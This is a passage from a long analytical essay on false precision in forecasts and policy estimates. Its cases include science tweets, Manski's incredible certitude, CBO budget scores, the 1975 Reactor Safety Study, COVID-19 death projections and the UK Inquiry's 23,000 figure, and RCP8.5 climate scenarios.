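### Sharing

Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, tested whether uncertain wording makes people less likely to pass on a claim. They collected 4.1 million English-language tweets, posted between November 2017 and January 2023, that contained phrases such as "study shows" or "new paper". About 2.4 million remained after they kept only unique texts. They explored a tenth of these, registered an analysis plan and then tested it on the other 2.16 million, which came from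 888,352 users.

A language model gave each tweet an uncertainty score from 1 to 7. It was trained on about 2,200 descriptions of scientific findings that people had rated for certainty. A tweet claiming that the cannabis compound CBD "may help reduce chronic pain" scored 5.42, while one claiming that a study "proves" there is no need for a second COVID-19 booster scored 2.26. The scores are rough, with a correlation of only 0.42 with people's ratings of 100 tweets, even though the researchers had picked those tweets from the two extremes.

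Tweets that expressed more uncertainty got fewer retweets. The estimates in the table are adjusted for follower count, tweet length, emotional language and several other features.

| Comparison | One point more uncertain | One standard deviation more uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Between users | 29% fewer retweets | 10% fewer |
| Between tweets by the same user | 10% fewer | 4% fewer |

The difference between users is larger but harder to interpret, because people who hedge a lot may differ from others in many ways, such as their profession or the subjects they tweet about. Comparing tweets by the same user removes most of these differences, and the remaining effect is small. If a user posted equal numbers of two kinds of tweet that were one standard deviation apart in certainty, the more certain kind would get about 51% of the retweets. The CBD and booster tweets are more than three points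 apart. For a gap that large, the same estimate implies about 28% fewer retweets for the uncertain kind, so the certain kind would get about 58%.

Stavrova and colleagues make the effect sound larger by comparing it with the effect of followers. By their calculation, being one standard deviation more certain increases retweets as much as having 42,717 extra followers, 34 times the median user's count. But this implies that going from about 1,200 followers to 44,000 would bring only 4% more retweets, which is hard to believe. The result probably reflects how their model handles a few enormous accounts more than it reflects the effect of certainty. Their comparison with moral and emotional language, a well-known predictor of sharing, is more convincing. The effect of certainty is larger than the 1.6% increase in retweets for one standard deviation more of such language.

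Even tweets by the same user describe different findings, so people may share the confident ones because their findings are stronger or more interesting. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 292 people. For ten of the tweets, they had ChatGPT write a certain and an uncertain version. In one pair, a study either "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic improves the absorption of amino acids or "suggests" that it "might potentially" do so. Each participant read five certain and five uncertain tweets.

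On a seven-point scale, participants were 0.27 points less willing to share the uncertain versions of the tweets, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. They trusted these versions 0.47 points less and expected their followers to find them less useful and less interesting. A tweet's perceived interest and usefulness predicted willingness to share it at least as well as trust did. A confident claim could therefore spread partly because it seems more interesting and useful, even among people who don't fully believe it.

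The experiment is better evidence that heavy hedging makes people less willing to share a tweet than that extra certainty makes them more willing. On the language model's scale, the "certain" versions averaged 3.32, almost the same as all the tweets in the main study (3.33), while the uncertain versions averaged 5.19. So participants were in effect comparing ordinary tweets with unusually hesitant ones. They also reported only what they would be willing to share, and people may behave differently on their own accounts.

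Both studies mainly concern words such as "might" and "suggests". Stavrova and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the earlier finding that numerical ranges do little or no harm to trust. Their results give a forecaster a reason to replace "deaths could possibly be much higher" with a range, but don't show whether a forecast of 9,000 to 11,000 deaths would spread further than one of 3,000 to 30,000.

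## Why policymakers ask for a single number

A forecaster who resists all these pressures may still have to give a single number because the official who asked for the forecast wants one. Economists tell a story, possibly apocryphal, in which a colleague gave President Lyndon Johnson a likely range for some quantity and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

Manski (2011) tells this story in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* to illustrate the pressure on analysts in Washington. By "incredible certitude" he means exact predictions that aren't credible because they rest on strong assumptions the analyst can't justify. Agencies can also have a financial motive. Manski quotes the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who remarked in 1963 that statistical offices might lose funding from Congress if they admitted too many doubts.

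### Certainty from assumptions

Data alone rarely yield an exact prediction, so an analyst who wants one has to add assumptions. Manski and Daniel Nagin studied whether confining young offenders in Utah made them less likely to reoffend. With no assumptions about how judges choose sentences, the data supported only weak conclusions. If one assumes that judges choose whichever sentence minimises reoffending, the data suggest that confining every offender would increase crime. If one assumes instead that judges confine the offenders they consider higher-risk, the same data suggest that it would reduce crime. An analyst who reported only one of these results would sound much more certain than the evidence allows.

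Manski distinguishes six practices that lead to incredible certitude. All the examples in the table are his except the last.

| Practice | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People generally accept a prediction as true, though it may not be | Official estimates of what a bill will cost |
| Duelling certitudes | Analysts make contradictory exact predictions from different assumptions | Two studies of cocaine policy |
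| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst picks assumptions that lead to a conclusion chosen in advance | Milton Friedman's case for school vouchers, which cited no evidence and left supporters of public schools to prove him wrong |
| Wishful extrapolation | An analyst uses untenable assumptions to apply findings to a new situation | Assuming that a drug that lowers cholesterol in a two-year trial will prevent heart attacks |
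| Illogical certitude | An analyst makes an error of logic | Treating a failure to reject a hypothesis as proof of it |
| Media overreach | Journalists report an analysis too early or exaggerate it | Some 1979 headlines about a reactor study, described below |

In the 1990s, analysts at RAND, a research institute, estimated that reducing US cocaine consumption by 1% would cost $783 million through control in the producing countries but $34 million through treatment. The Institute for Defense Analyses put the cost of action in the producing countries at a few tens of millions of dollars. The director of the White House drug office cited the first study in favour of treatment, and the chairman of a congressional subcommittee cited the second in favour of interdiction. Manski chaired a National Research Council committee that examined both studies and concluded that neither gave a usable estimate.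 Both offered exact figures, so precision can't explain why either side preferred its study, but each study gave politicians a number for a policy they supported.

### A budget estimate that everyone treats as exact

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates how much a bill would raise or lower the federal deficit, usually over ten years. Members of both parties wait eagerly for these "scores", and journalists mostly report them as fact. In March 2010, the office estimated that the health care legislation known as Obamacare would reduce deficits by $138 billion between 2010 and 2019. Its 25-page letter to Congress gave no range and didn't explain how the office had reached the figure. Economists know that such scores are rough. Alan Auerbach wrote that for similar estimates of tax changes, one could often honestly report a number twice or half as large.

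For the following decade, the same letter estimated that the deficit would fall by between 0.25 and 0.5 per cent of national output, which it called a broad range. The office's director, Douglas Elmendorf, explained that people's health, insurance and the way doctors practise could all change in ways that are hard to predict. Manski points out that some of these changes could occur soon after the law passed, so it makes no sense to express uncertainty only from the eleventh year. He attributes the lack of a range for the first ten years to the formal role of ten-year scores in the budget process.

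Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, rejected the score and calculated that the law would increase deficits by $562 billion. His figure differed from the official one by $700 billion and was just as exact. Such a dispute is hard to settle even after ten years, because nobody can observe what the deficit would have been without the law.

Budget scoring shows that an institution can demand false precision, but it is weaker evidence that precision wins influence. Congress uses the Congressional Budget Office's scores because the law gives them an official role and the office has a reputation for impartiality. Congress might well keep using the scores if they came with ranges, although Holtz-Eakin told Manski that he expected members to be highly displeased.

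### Reasons to prefer a single figure

In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, Manski considers three reasons exact predictions might benefit society. One is that people can't cope with uncertainty. Clinical psychologists do treat patients who find it intolerable, but surveys suggest that only 3% to 7% of people ever have the associated anxiety disorder. People in overconfidence experiments also seldom claim to be completely certain. Manski thinks there is little evidence for this argument, and a later finding that people follow advice slightly more when it comes with an interval supports his view.

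Another possible benefit is that planning for one outcome takes less effort than planning for many. Manski works out when this shortcut is good enough. Suppose an official rates the results of each policy from 0 to 1, and the single forecast she has been given is right with probability *p*. If it is right, the best policy will score *a* and the next best *b*. The most she could gain by also analysing the other possibilities is

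*pb* + (1 − *p*) − *pa*,

or nothing if this is negative. The formula allows for the worst case, in which her chosen policy would score 0 whenever the forecast is wrong and some other policy would score 1.

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.5, she can safely rely on the forecast when it is at least 72% likely to be right. If it is only 20% likely to be right, she could lose up to 0.72 by relying on it. The shortcut is therefore least safe when the evidence is thin, as it is for the risks discussed here. An official who plans for exactly 10,000 deaths also has no reason to fund research into whether there will be 3,000 or 30,000, or to divide patients between two treatments in case one fails.

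The third argument is about coordination, and it leads to the best case for single figures, which is that people can compare, audit and act on them. Suppose a budget rule forbids any bill that would increase the deficit, and a bill could save as much as $50 billion or cost as much as $30 billion. The range alone doesn't determine whether the bill can proceed, and each side will quote the end that suits it. Similarly, Congress can't divide its seats among the states without one population figure for each state, even though the census contains errors. Central banks had a related need when they adopted a shared estimate of climate damage.

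Manski accepts this argument for accounting purposes, but it doesn't justify leaving out the range. He suggests that the CBO publish a low and a high score and, if it needs an official figure, use a fixed convention to pick a number between them. If the convention were the midpoint, the bill in the example would count as saving $10 billion and could proceed, but members would also know that it might increase the deficit. He admits that Congress wouldn't necessarily make better decisions with this information, since its members are rivals who may use it against each other.

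British practice shows that governments can work with ranges. By 2011, agencies that proposed legislation had to give upper and lower bounds for its costs and benefits as well as a central estimate. The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as a chart of probabilities since 1996. These examples are evidence against the idea that policymakers need a single number and nothing else, though they don't prove that ministers use the ranges well.

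### The Reactor Safety Study

In the 1970s, US nuclear regulators published a very low estimate of the risk from reactors, then disowned it shortly before a serious accident. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had published an estimate in 1957 of the harm a severe reactor accident could do, but it had no method for calculating how likely one was. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that some experts refused to give any probability because doing so would encourage the belief that one could be found.

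An update in 1965 predicted even worse consequences. A contractor estimated the probability of a major accident at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The lower probability would mean one major accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The commission never published the update. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the commission refused but promised a new study. Thomas Wellock, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writes in its online history *The Reactor Safety Study* that officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely.

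Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work from 1972. The NRC, which had taken over reactor regulation, published the final report as WASH-1400 in October 1975.

No commercial reactor of the kind Rasmussen's team studied had ever suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, so the team calculated the probability of one from the failure rates of parts. They used event trees to start from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and trace what would happen depending on which safety systems worked. They used fault trees to work backwards from a safety system's failure to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

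Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The core then melts only if both emergency pumps fail, and each pump fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, so the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, such as a maintenance error, a core melt is about 11 times as likely, so a small mistake about shared causes can greatly change the estimate.

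The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In its executive summary, the study estimated that 100 reactors had a one in a million chance per year of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people, and gave the same chance for a meteor striking a US population centre and killing 1,000 people. The passage about meteors left out the uncertainty in the reactor estimate, which notes under the summary's charts gave as a factor of five in either direction, or anywhere from one in 200,000 to one in 5 million.

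The comparison also counted only people who would die soon after the accident. A separate table in the summary covers long-term illness. It implies that 100 reactors had about a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that would cause around 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, for a total that could reach thousands. Such an accident was about 100 times as likely as the meteor strike.

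Officials repeated the most reassuring comparisons. Dixy Lee Ray, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Critics objected that poker odds are known far more precisely than the odds of a reactor accident.

### The review and the accident

In 1977, Congressman Morris Udall complained that the report gave a misleading impression of certainty and asked for a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) were certain that the study's error bounds were too narrow, but they couldn't say by how much, or whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. The study's team had too little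 data and had dealt poorly with shared causes of failure, which could make the estimate too low. But they had also made cautious assumptions elsewhere and given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which could make it too high.

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless considered event and fault trees a sound method and wanted the NRC to use them more. They were harsher about the executive summary, which the public and policymakers read far more than any other part, and called it a poor description of the report. The study's error bounds were too narrow, and its comparison with meteors added false precision by leaving them out. These are two of the faults that people often confuse.

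The NRC accepted these findings on 18 January 1979. In a statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, it withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said that it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Its staff could still use the study's probabilities to compare alternative designs if they took the criticisms into account. The New York Times reported in a headline that the agency had revoked its support for the study. The NRC (2024) has since released a reply to a letter from that month, in which it explained that it had not withdrawn support for the study itself.

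On 28 March, a relief valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, while the controls indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed importantly to the risk, whereas engineers had previously worried more about large leaks. The team had also predicted that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant, and the accident did not expose the public to a significant dose of radiation.

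Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had warned that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the findings about small leaks and human error. The agency had publicised the study's least reliable result, the estimate of overall risk, and made too little use of its ranking of dangers. Afterwards, both major investigations of the accident recommended wider use of the method, according to the Federal Register (1995).

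### How long a rare event takes to correct a number

When the study came out, reactors of the relevant type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. If the true rate was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of seeing no melts in that time was 99%. If the rate was 20 times higher, the chance was still 82%, so the record gave little evidence about which rate was right. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than one in 20,000 would have required about 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or 600 years of running 100 reactors.

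A single accident can provide more information than many years without one. If reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by the time of Three Mile Island, the study's estimate implied a 2.5% chance of at least one core melt. A rate five times higher would have implied a 12% chance. The accident is therefore evidence that the estimate was too low, but one event can't show by how much. Bartel reports that Robert Budnitz, a member of Lewis's group, judged in 2015 that the study's frequencies were "more or less right".

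Nobody could have checked the model's calibration before it had its influence, because that would have meant waiting for outcomes. But experts can find overprecision without outcomes. Lewis and colleagues found it by examining the data and statistics, which they could have done in 1975. About 90 people and organisations had sent comments on the draft, but Lewis's group found that Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some of the best criticisms. The independent review began only in July 1977, 21 months after the NRC published the number and more than three years after Ray first presented estimates from the study to Congress.

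## Pandemic projections and intervals that were too narrow

Testing the Reactor Safety Study against real accidents would have taken centuries, but anyone could compare a COVID-19 forecast with the next day's deaths. In March 2020, models from Imperial College London and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington became famous before anyone had made many such comparisons. Imperial's best-known figure for American deaths was 2.2 million and IHME's was 81,000. Much of the gap arose because Imperial's figure was for an epidemic to which nobody responded, while IHME assumed that every state would soon impose strict social distancing.

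### How Imperial reached 510,000 deaths

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a program built for influenza planning. The program simulates individuals who live in households and mix at school, at work and in the wider community. In the simulation, about a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere.

Ferguson and colleagues assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, a number known as R0, and that 0.9% of infected people would die. Without control measures or changes in behaviour, 81% of the population would catch the virus. About 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. They called this scenario unlikely. They also simulated many policies, and their totals for Britain over two years of repeated lockdowns ranged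 from 5,600 to 120,000 deaths.

The team gave no interval for its projection of 510,000 deaths. Varying R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 produced the range of 410,000 to 550,000 mentioned in the first section, but the fatality rate was much less certain. The team's 95% interval for that rate was 0.4% to 1.4%, but it did not use this interval to calculate a range for the death toll. Deaths in such a scenario are roughly proportional to the fatality rate, so the interval implies a toll of about 230,000 to 790,000.

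Later evidence suggests that the range for R0 was too narrow as well. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021), also led from Imperial, estimated R0 in England at 2.8, with an interval of 2.5 to 3.3. This central estimate is higher than any value Ferguson and colleagues tried. Their assumed fatality rate was closer to the study's estimate of 1.0% at the start of the first wave.

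Report 9's main recommendation did not depend on a precise death toll. Under the best policy that only slowed the epidemic, about 250,000 people in Britain would still die, and demand for intensive care would peak at eight times capacity. If the virus had been as mild as the low end of the team's interval, and the need for intensive care had fallen in proportion, demand would still have peaked at about three and a half times capacity. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppressing the epidemic with much stricter measures was the only viable strategy. They had reached this conclusion for the UK only in the previous few days, after new data from Italy and the UK doubled the expected demand for intensive care.

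The British government announced voluntary restrictions on 16 March, the day Report 9 came out, and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. By then it had been hearing from Imperial's modellers for weeks. *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020), from the same group, the MRC Centre for Global Infectious Disease Analysis, is dated 2 March. Steven Riley, who co-wrote Report 9, also sat on the government's modelling committee, as he confirmed in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023).

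### How IHME reached 81,000 deaths

IHME released its first model on 26 March. According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, its scientists avoided simulating transmission because most such models could not account for how people and governments would respond to the epidemic. They fitted a curve to recorded deaths instead, on the assumption that cumulative deaths per head follow the same S-shape everywhere:

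cumulative death rate on day *t* = (*p*/2) × [1 + erf(*α*(*t* − *β*))].

Here erf is the Gaussian error function, a standard S-shaped curve. The parameter *p* is the final death rate, *β* is the day daily deaths peak, and *α* sets how sharply the epidemic rises and falls. Daily deaths therefore form a symmetrical bell curve.

A state with only a few deaths had too little data to determine all three numbers, so the team borrowed information from other places. Wuhan was the only one where a large epidemic had run its course, and its data largely determined how much social distancing would reduce deaths in the model. The team assumed that states without strict measures would adopt them within a week and keep them.

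IHME projected about 81,000 American deaths over four months, with a 95% interval of 38,000 to 162,000. Its press release, *New COVID-19 forecasts*, included the range. The interval for the shortage of intensive care beds at the peak was proportionally wider, from 2,432 to 57,955. These national ranges were not especially narrow, but IHME also predicted that daily deaths would drop below ten sometime between 31 May and 6 June, a window of only one week.

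Readers did not always see the ranges. Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) opened by stating that 2,271 people would die on 15 April and that the country would be short of 61,509 hospital beds. Given its title, the article may have used such exact figures ironically.

The March interval held up reasonably well. *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* reports more than 125,000 confirmed deaths by 1 July, well above the central estimate but inside the range. IHME's April update was much further off. It lowered the central estimate to about 60,000, a total the country passed before the end of the month.

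### Checking the intervals

IHME also issued daily forecasts for each state, which provided about 200 outcomes in four days. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared these forecasts with the deaths recorded by Johns Hopkins University. The table shows the results for forecasts made one day ahead.

| Version of the model | Forecasts for | States inside the 95% interval | Width of intervals |
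|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 March to 2 April | 24% to 49% | Narrow |
| April revisions | 4 to 29 April | 74% to 100% | Much wider |
| Early May revision | 2 May | 45% | Narrower again |

On the worst day, death counts in 76% of states fell outside a prediction interval that should have missed 5% of them. The errors also changed direction. On 30 March, deaths were below the interval in 47% of states and above it in 26%. The next day, they were below it in 16% and above it in 51%.

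Coverage improved in April because IHME widened the intervals, but its central estimates got no more accurate. Marchant and colleagues doubted that intervals this wide were much use for planning. When IHME narrowed them in May, coverage fell sharply.

Other modellers' forecasts were also inaccurate. *A Case Study in Model Failure* (2020) tested four models' forecasts of daily deaths in New York State between late March and early June. Only 10.2% of the predictions came within 10% of the recorded number, and no model was clearly more accurate than the others.

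### Scenario or forecast?

*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (Schroeder 2021) defends IHME against the charge that its April estimate of 60,000 deaths was badly wrong. The model's website was headed "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and much of the country never had distancing that strict. On this reading, IHME described a best case, and the 107,000 deaths by the end of May don't show that its estimate was wrong. If the estimate was right, weaker measures led to about 47,000 additional deaths by then.

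The White House cited the model when it recommended a short extension of much weaker measures, which Schroeder considers a misuse of the model. But IHME shares the blame for the confusion. Its director, Christopher Murray, answered critics by saying "We were willing to make a forecast". Schroeder, a philosopher who had been a visiting fellow at IHME and had published with Murray, accepts that the institute could have explained the model better.

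The defence works for the national total but not for the daily state forecasts, whose intervals were too narrow. People who die of COVID-19 usually caught it weeks earlier, so a governor who refuses to close businesses today has almost no effect on tomorrow's deaths.

### Why the curve gave narrow intervals

IHME calculated its uncertainty from doubt about the curve's parameters and from differences between places. That measures how well the team knew the underlying curve, but the number of deaths a state reports each day also varies by chance. Suppose a state's true average is 10 deaths a day and a modeller is confident it is between 8 and 12. Even if each death is independent of the others, daily counts will range from about 4 to 17, and only 57% will be between 8 and 12. Reporting delays make the counts more erratic. This variation would explain why so many states reported deaths below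 their intervals one day and above them the next.

The assumption that every epidemic has the same shape causes a different problem, which matters more for long-range forecasts. If a state has had 1,000 deaths when daily deaths peak, a symmetrical curve implies another 1,000, but there will be another 2,000 if deaths take twice as long to fall as they took to rise. No values of *p*, *α* and *β* can produce such a slow decline, so the model's intervals leave out uncertainty about the curve's shape. Johns Hopkins' review of *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths* made the same criticism and added that the method could not capture a resurgence.

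Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, pointed out that different bell curves can fit the early data equally well and imply very different totals. They also noted how quickly the forecasts changed. On 27 March, IHME predicted 10,243 deaths in New York, with a range of 5,167 to 26,444. Three days later it predicted 15,546, with a range of 8,016 to 22,255. The central estimate rose by half while the range shrank by a third. But the new estimate was well inside the old range, so the change alone doesn't prove that the ranges were too narrow.

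### Whether precision won them influence

Jewell and colleagues, one of whom worked at Imperial, wrote that the model's "appearance of certainty is seductive" when people are desperate to know what will happen. This directly states the claim that apparent precision wins influence, but they offered no evidence that officials chose the model for that reason, and there are other good explanations for the choice.

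Officials could use IHME's projections at once. IHME published the first daily estimates of deaths, beds and ventilators for every state over the following four months, and it says that hospitals and state governments had asked for the analysis. In Hawaii, officials had to decide whether to convert hotel rooms or a convention centre into hospital wards. *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling* reports that they turned to IHME because they had no other guidance or tools and few if any epidemiologists to advise them. A model with wider intervals would presumably have attracted them just as much. At the White House, Deborah Birx cited the model on 29 March, and Schroeder notes that it closely matched the government's own predictions. That match may have helped it win influence.

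The first section suggested comparing successive versions of one model. The IHME model allows this, because its intervals widened sharply in early April. Schroeder says policymakers used the early April version for critical decisions, so the wider intervals evidently did not deter them. This is only weak evidence against the claim that precision wins influence, since nobody measured how much officials relied on each version, and they may have looked only at the central estimate.

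Report 9 is harder to classify. Its main figures had no intervals, so false precision could have helped it gain influence only through the single numbers, since "510,000" is easier to remember and repeat than "somewhere between 230,000 and 790,000". But Imperial's modellers were already advising the government, and their warning about intensive care would have held even with a much wider range. These cases show that overprecise forecasts can become influential, but not that overprecision made them influential.

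### The Forecast Hub

Jewell and colleagues recommended that policymakers consult several models, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was already doing so. In April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams each week and combined them into a single "ensemble" forecast.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, assessed 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths in the 50 states, up to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. They used a version of the interval score described in the first section, where lower is better, and scaled it so that the baseline scored 1. The baseline forecast was that deaths would stay at the latest week's level.

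| Model | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| IHME | 59% | 25% | 0.79 |
| Baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |

Most models gave intervals that were too narrow, and three had 95% intervals that contained the actual value less than half the time. By this time IHME was simulating transmission, so curve fitting can't have been the only cause of its narrow intervals. IHME still scored better than the baseline, whose coverage was much closer to 95%. This can happen when the better-calibrated model's intervals are very wide.

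The ensemble had the best overall score and was consistent, ranking in the top half of models more than 75% of the time. But it produced the single best forecast less often than any other model, so a weekly prize for the best forecast would rarely have gone to it.

The CDC published the ensemble every week and used it in official communications, so a forecast can win official adoption without being overprecise. But the CDC had helped create the Hub and did not choose the ensemble from competing forecasts. Forecasting deaths a few weeks ahead is also a favourable case, with plenty of data and rapid feedback.

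Even there, calibration failed during some surges. In several that Cramer and colleagues examined, such as in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. Forecasts of new cases were worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) report in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that coverage for states and territories fell below 50% in November 2020, even for the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts. The CDC checked the forecasts' calibration and, after repeated failures, stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, 13 months after the first clear failure.

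### The Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

On 20 November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its report on the government's pandemic decisions. Its executive summary stated that locking down on or immediately after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the government did, would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000.

The figure comes from Knock and colleagues and from evidence that Neil Ferguson, who led Report 9, gave to the Inquiry. Knock and colleagues simulated transmission in seven English regions, including care homes and hospitals. They fitted the model to records of deaths, admissions, test results and antibodies, then reran it with an earlier lockdown. Estimated deaths up to 1 July fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). With the 48,600 held fixed, that interval implies that an earlier lockdown would have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

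Even that range depends on assumptions about how people would have reacted to restrictions when fewer had died. It also covers deaths only up to 1 July, and Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions also came earlier. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, which used a simpler model of case growth, estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June. That is slightly above the top of the range implied by Knock and colleagues, which suggests that the choice of model matters as much as the uncertainty within a single model.

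The wording became more definite as others repeated the estimate. Knock and colleagues wrote that an earlier lockdown "could have" reduced deaths, and the body of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's 800-page report says the same. Its executive summary says that modelling "has established" that deaths "would have been reduced". The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that "modelling shows" this and gives no range. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* says that the delay "led to 23,000 more deaths", though it attributes this to the report.

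UnHerd (2025) immediately published an article accusing the Inquiry of ignoring research on whether lockdowns reduce mortality. In February 2026, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, GB News).

The Office for Statistics Regulation agreed with part of this. Its head, Ed Humpherson, wrote to the Inquiry in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated the certainty of the result. He did not question the Inquiry's conclusions about the timing of the lockdown, but he had also found that the executive summary misdescribed the scenario. Ferguson confirmed that the model had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore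 an estimate of the combined effect, and the earlier voluntary measures alone might have prevented some of those deaths.

The Inquiry's secretary replied the same month in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*. Connah accepted that "established" was too definitive and said that the Inquiry had introduced stronger checks on statistics in its summaries. He maintained that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and not on one model. He also said that the paper had not made clear that it moved the voluntary measures too, and that Ferguson's confirmation of this "does not change the position". The paper's lack of clarity, which Humpherson also acknowledged, excuses the mistake. Connah's claim about the confirmation is less convincing, because the Inquiry itself had suggested that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made a lockdown shorter or unnecessary, and a figure that combines the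 two measures can't show how much the lockdown would have added.

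## Climate scenarios read as forecasts, and a retracted damage estimate

Climate research has a counterpart to Report 9's estimate of 510,000 deaths. For years, scientists and journalists described the results of a very high emissions scenario, RCP8.5, as the future the world was heading for. Wider uncertainty intervals would not have fixed this, because the mistake was presenting a scenario as a forecast. Intervals were part of the problem, however, in a 2024 study that estimated warming would cost 19% of the world's income. Central banks adopted the study's method within seven months, and its authors retracted the study 13 months after that.

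### How a high scenario became "business as usual"

Climate models calculate how the atmosphere responds to greenhouse gases, but not how much gas people will emit. Modellers therefore agree on a few emissions pathways and run all their models on each. Around 2010 they settled on four "representative concentration pathways", or RCPs, and named each after the extra heating humans would be causing in 2100. Under RCP8.5, the highest, this heating reaches 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Its designers assumed a large population, slow technical progress, no climate policy and several times as much coal use as today. A newer version, SSP5-8.5, reaches the same level through rapid economic growth powered by fossil fuels.

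Modellers had good reasons to want such a pathway. A full climate model takes so much computing time that they can run only a handful of scenarios, which have to span a wide range of futures. Strong heating also makes the climate's response easier to detect. Simulated weather varies by chance from run to run. Averaging reduces this noise only by the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a response half as large takes four times as many runs. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) expect modellers to need more runs to tell low-emissions scenarios apart.

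RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without any climate policy, so it was the obvious one to compare with a low pathway when researchers wanted to show the benefits of cutting emissions. But it was never a typical no-policy scenario, because its designers had taken it from near the top of the range. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that scientific and popular writers still widely described it as "business as usual", which most people would take to mean the future to expect if nothing changes.

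The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release *38 trillion dollars in damages each year* (2024) shows how this affected reporting. In it, the scientist Leonie Wenz said that without drastic and immediate emissions cuts, economic losses would grow to as much as 60% by 2100. That figure came from a scenario based on RCP8.5. Most futures that researchers consider likely fall between immediate drastic cuts and RCP8.5, but the press release did not mention them.

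### The dispute over RCP8.5

In *Emissions*, a comment in Nature, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Hausfather had argued a month earlier that business as usual would probably lead to about 3 °C of warming, rather than the 3 to 5 °C people usually cited. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, the climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) complained that a Wall Street Journal op-ed had relied on Hausfather's argument while dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts.

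Later that year, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They judged the scenario by cumulative emissions, because warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) people have emitted. Their institute, Woodwell Climate, reported in its summary, *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, that RCP8.5 was within 1% of actual cumulative emissions since 2005 and was also the best match up to mid-century under governments' current and stated policies.

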